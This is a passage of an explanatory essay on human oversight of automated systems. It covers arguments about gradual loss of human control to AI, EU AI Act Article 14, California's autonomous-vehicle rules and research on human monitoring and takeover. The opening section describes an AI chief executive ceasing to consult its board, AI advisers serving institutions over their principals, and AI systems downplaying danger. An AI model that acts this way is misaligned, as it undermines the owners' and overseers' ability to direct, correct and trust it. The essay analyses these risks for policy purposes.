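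### Would better-aligned systems solve the problem?

These writers mostly call an AI system aligned if it does what its developer or owner wants. Readers of Critch's post asked why an aligned AI chief executive would let its company ruin the air and water that its shareholders need. They argued that it would surely explain the danger to the board.

Critch replied that by then the software would no longer consult the board often enough to have that conversation. In his account, the board and its automated chief executive at first meet regularly to check that the company is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down while its rivals speed up, so the board tells the software to act without meeting first. The software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. No board can stop on its own, although each wishes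 the others would stop.

He also treats alignment as a matter of degree, so tiny shortfalls can add up. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99 percent of the match between a company's actions and its owners' wishes. If the losses compound and nobody corrects them, only 37 percent of the match remains after 10,000 decisions. The assumption that nobody corrects them is a strong one, since an owner who checks even occasionally can restore much of the match.

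Hammond and colleagues support a narrower version of Critch's point, that perfectly obedient systems can still come into conflict if their owners want different things. In the invented shortage, both grocers' agents do exactly what their owners want, and the town's food is still badly shared out. Rationing or an agreement between the grocers could fix this, but better alignment would not.

AI might also help people keep control. Software can read transactions as fast as other software makes them, which makes audits less likely to fail as they do in Critch's story. Davidson expects millions of AI systems to work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, so he doubts that AI would remain slightly misaligned for long. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI that is wiser than the people it replaces.

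Defenders of the argument answer that firms and leaders who pause to ask for advice will lose to those who don't. They add that an AI adviser working for a government or company may serve the institution's interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge. An auditing program can also make the same errors as the program it checks, and models from different companies often share errors. People may also not want to hear the warning. When Davidson tries to make the best case for the theory, he imagines that most people choose AI systems that play down the danger.

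Software that can explain a supply chain to an inspector would still be better than records that nobody has time to read. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, along with taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI may decide alone. They regard the limits mostly as stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them.

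They also suggest measuring the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For food, a government could also estimate how much of the usual supply human-run firms could deliver within a week if the automated ones stopped, and how long they would need to deliver the rest.

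## What the law asks of human oversight, and whether people can supply it

Strict limits on what AI may decide alone are still mostly proposals. Regulators have relied more on the milder safeguard of making sure a person can watch an automated system and step in. The European Union's AI Act requires this for some systems, and California has written detailed rules for the staff who support driverless vehicles. Both depend on people being able to step in effectively, which psychologists have questioned for decades.

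### Understand, monitor, override, stop

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Those people must be able to do four things:

- Understand: know what the system can and can't do, and interpret its output correctly.
- Monitor: spot faults and unexpected behaviour, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
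- Override: decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse what it has decided.
- Stop: interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Suppose software sets the traffic lights in a city centre. An operator should know that the software has never handled a stadium crowd, notice when a junction has shown red in every direction for five minutes, and change those lights by hand. The operator should also be able to switch the whole system back to fixed timings.

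The developer can build these controls in or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires the measures to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it sets no time limits. It specifies how many people are needed only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

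Article 14's stop requirement suits a single machine better than a fleet. The robotaxis in Wuhan became a hazard because they stopped, and engineers must work out for themselves what a safe state would be for 100 cars at once.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A system is high-risk if it does one of the jobs listed in an annex to the Act, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs a safety assessment by an outside body.

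Road-traffic management is on the list of high-risk uses, but only under two conditions. The system must be a safety component, and its user must be an organisation designated as critical under a separate EU directive, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights counts as high-risk, but software that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change does not.

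Ordinary ordering and routing software also falls outside the high-risk list, even when decisions are delegated to it. The list covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not food. A government could designate a supermarket chain as critical under the directive on critical organisations, which does cover food distribution, but that would not bring the chain's ordering software under Article 14. Routing software can still be high-risk if it allocates work to drivers according to their behaviour or personal traits, because the list also includes employment.

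The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software has no safety function if its developer intends it only for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or automation. But a component is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, so an AI system that steers a tractor is not exempt merely because it automates steering.

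Article 14 doesn't apply directly to most vehicles, though. The annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu groups farm and forestry vehicles with cars and trains, as products that their own safety laws mainly govern. Lawmakers are supposed to add equivalent requirements to those laws "in due course". The Omnibus also moved other machinery, which would include a fruit-picking robot, into this group, but with a firm deadline.

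| Use of AI | Does Article 14 apply? | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights for a critical organisation | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Giving traffic staff information only | No | – |
| Safety components of cars, trains and tractors | Indirectly, through vehicle and rail laws | No fixed date |
| Safety components of other farm machinery | Indirectly, through machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
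| Ordering stock or planning delivery routes | Usually not | – |

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed jobs and a year later for products. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed jobs and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many older systems will have longer to comply. If a developer has sold even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their older systems into line, and these probably include many cities' traffic lights. The exemption gives developers time, but it also gives them a reason to leave a model unchanged even when traffic conditions change.

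### California's rules for remote staff

California's rules for driverless vehicles are much more specific, and they treat the people who oversee the vehicles as part of the system that needs a permit. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules' adoption on 28 April.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information, advice or a new goal, and needs a driving licence, as well as training and certification for each type of request. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, and needs a state permit and a clean driving record. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these requirements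 to commercial services.

A company must describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants to have available at a given time, but the sections on remote staff set no minimum number. The company must also have a backup communications network, report the average and longest delays between vehicle and assistant, and explain what its vehicles do if the connection fails. These requirements cover the right issues after what happened in San Francisco and Wuhan, but a company can describe a staffing plan that it has never tested in a major disruption.

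The emergency rules are easier to check. Since 1 July 2026, companies running cars and other lighter driverless vehicles have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person answering must know the vehicle's situation. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid it. The deadline applies only to sending the order, and a car boxed in at a dark junction may not be able to leave.

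California also opened its roads to driverless lorries. A company must test for 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one, with at least 100,000 miles of each in California. The lorries may use only specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. They must keep off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres. If roadworks force a detour, staff can't rely only on an ordinary mapping program, because it may not show which roads a heavy lorry may legally use. Remote lorry drivers must also follow limits on working hours and take drug and alcohol tests.

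For cars, the minimum is 50,000 miles in each phase. Fifty cars could meet it by driving 1,000 miles each, but that would not show how 800 cars share one pool of assistants. The new rules let the DMV partly address this by restricting a company's fleet size, speed, locations or weather conditions. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, and it could also cap a fleet until the company shows that it has enough staff for a surge.

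*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the DMV has wide discretion over permits because the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". It also reports that the Teamsters, a union representing drivers, vowed legal action, and that leading state and federal politicians promised to overturn the rules.

In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the British government to ban remote driving from abroad, because the authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country. The ban would not cover assistants like Waymo's in the Philippines, who advise cars but don't drive them.

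### Advice for industrial control systems

Cold stores, conveyor belts and irrigation pumps run on operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to decide whether AI suits the job at all, keep people responsible for safety decisions, and build in ways for the equipment to fail safely. They also caution against letting language models make safety decisions.

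The agencies warn, in advice that isn't binding, that staff who come to depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Article 14 leaves this risk out. A company could give its operators a working stop button and clear authority to use it, but have nobody who remembers how to run the cold store by hand.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only what they understand well enough to program, so human operators are left with whatever was too difficult. Typically, the operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

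The skills needed to take over fade without practice, so a worker who once ran the plant by hand may be less able to do so after years of watching it run itself. Bainbridge also saw that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the job manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

Operators also need to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge noted that some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. She also argued that if a company uses a computer because it decides faster or better than people, a person can't realistically check each decision as it is made.

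She suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. That same rarity makes the spending harder to justify.

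Later evidence supports much of this, but some skills fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. By the same logic, a warehouse worker may still know how to load a lorry but not how to decide which orders should go first.

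### How well people watch and take over

Experiments on monitoring began with wartime radar operators, who sometimes missed signals late in a watch. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved one step a second but occasionally jumped two, and press a key whenever they saw a jump. *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reported that they missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26 percent in the second.

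A reliable machine can make its human monitors less attentive. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked 24 volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a program monitored the engines. The volunteers caught 33 percent of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures.

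People supervising a car can also fail to prevent a crash while watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 76 people supervising a highly reliable self-driving system on a test track. At the end of the drive, the car failed to react to a stationary object in its lane. Twenty-one people, or 28 percent, hit the object while looking at it. They had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Many of them apparently expected the car to avoid the object.

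Other experiments measure how long a driver takes to regain control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, during which a car at that speed would travel about 800 metres.

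Drivers usually take over from automated systems faster in emergencies. *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds across 129 studies. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues warned distracted drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse.

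These drivers were already sitting in the car, whereas a remote assistant sees the scene through cameras and may have been helping a different car moments before. But most remote assistance doesn't require such a quick response, because the car has already slowed or stopped. The harder problem is how many cars one person can look after.

### One person, many vehicles

Robotics researchers use a simple formula, known as fan-out, to estimate this:

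vehicles per person = (time a vehicle runs alone + time it needs attention) ÷ time it needs attention

Waymo had about one agent on duty for every 43 cars in February 2026. If each request for help took an agent one minute, that would be enough as long as each car drove for 42 minutes between requests, since (42 + 1) ÷ 1 = 43. If unusual conditions made every car need help after every 4 minutes of driving, one agent could support only 5 cars. Waymo says its agents answer within seconds on average, so their normal capacity is probably much higher, but it would also fall if cars needed help more often.

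The formula also holds only if people can work without pause and questions never arrive together. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), people redirected simulated missiles in flight, and their performance suffered when they were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. At that limit, the agent in the example could support 30 cars on an ordinary day and three or four on a bad one.

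One person can manage far more machines if the machines handle most problems themselves. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on military field exercises in which one commander directed more than 100 drones and ground robots. Sensors worn by the commander indicated overload at times, usually for a few minutes, but the missions continued. This is encouraging for fleets on ordinary days, but the exercises took place on closed sites. On a public road, a vehicle that waits a few minutes for instructions could delay an ambulance.

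### When stepping in makes things worse

Even a person who steps in on time may make the wrong decision. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but operators misread the reactor's state and cut the flow of water. Waymo has acknowledged that in January 2024 a remote agent mistakenly sent one of its cars through a red light in San Francisco. In the experiment at a car-parts retailer, buyers who overruled the software reduced profitability overall.

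*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Adding a person tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Requiring staff to approve every order could therefore make ordering worse on most days, even if it prevents a disaster in a year like 2020.

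People can oversee a machine well when the job suits them. The volunteers who only had to watch the engines caught nearly every failure, and the car-parts buyers did better than the software on new products. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in claiming there is no evidence that such oversight works. But a law that merely assigns somebody to oversee a machine doesn't ensure they can do it well, and one expert in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

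### What a person needs in order to step in

An overseer needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act. Ordering software can often provide that time with little disruption. If it holds any order more than three times the usual size until a manager has looked at it, a few deliveries will be late but most orders will go out as normal. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour can't wait for a person to decide what to do, so its designers have to make it safe without human intervention.

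Overseers also need authority. In Louisville, transportation staff found many of the faults in the bus routes before school opened, but they had little say over the launch. Article 26 would require a company to give its overseers authority, but a junior dispatcher who can halt a fleet may still hesitate if the company counts every unnecessary halt against staff. Managers could agree on some rules in advance, such as suspending new rides once requests for help have waited more than two minutes.

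A company should base its staffing on the worst hour it can reasonably expect. Keeping that many people on duty all year is expensive, so it could train other employees to help, reduce the number of vehicles on the road when conditions worsen, or design vehicles that need help less often. A regulator could test the arrangement by having a tenth of the fleet send simulated requests within ten minutes and measuring how long the last request waits for an answer. That measurement would add a concrete figure to the staffing description California requires.

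Manual practice has to be regular, and it should include decisions as well as physical tasks. A warehouse could run one quiet shift a month without its software. Work would be slower and some orders would go out late, but staff would find out which information they can get only from the software. A quiet shift won't fully prepare them for a Christmas rush, so they would also need to rehearse choosing which deliveries to drop when they can't make them all.

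Finally, the person needs a way to keep working without the system. The corn farmers who had kept their row markers could go on planting in May 2024, while others who were just as skilled had to stop. A grocer might keep a recent stock list outside the main system, along with suppliers' phone numbers and an agreed standard order. Staff could test these by taking the ordering software offline for an afternoon and trying to order the next day's milk from the dairy.
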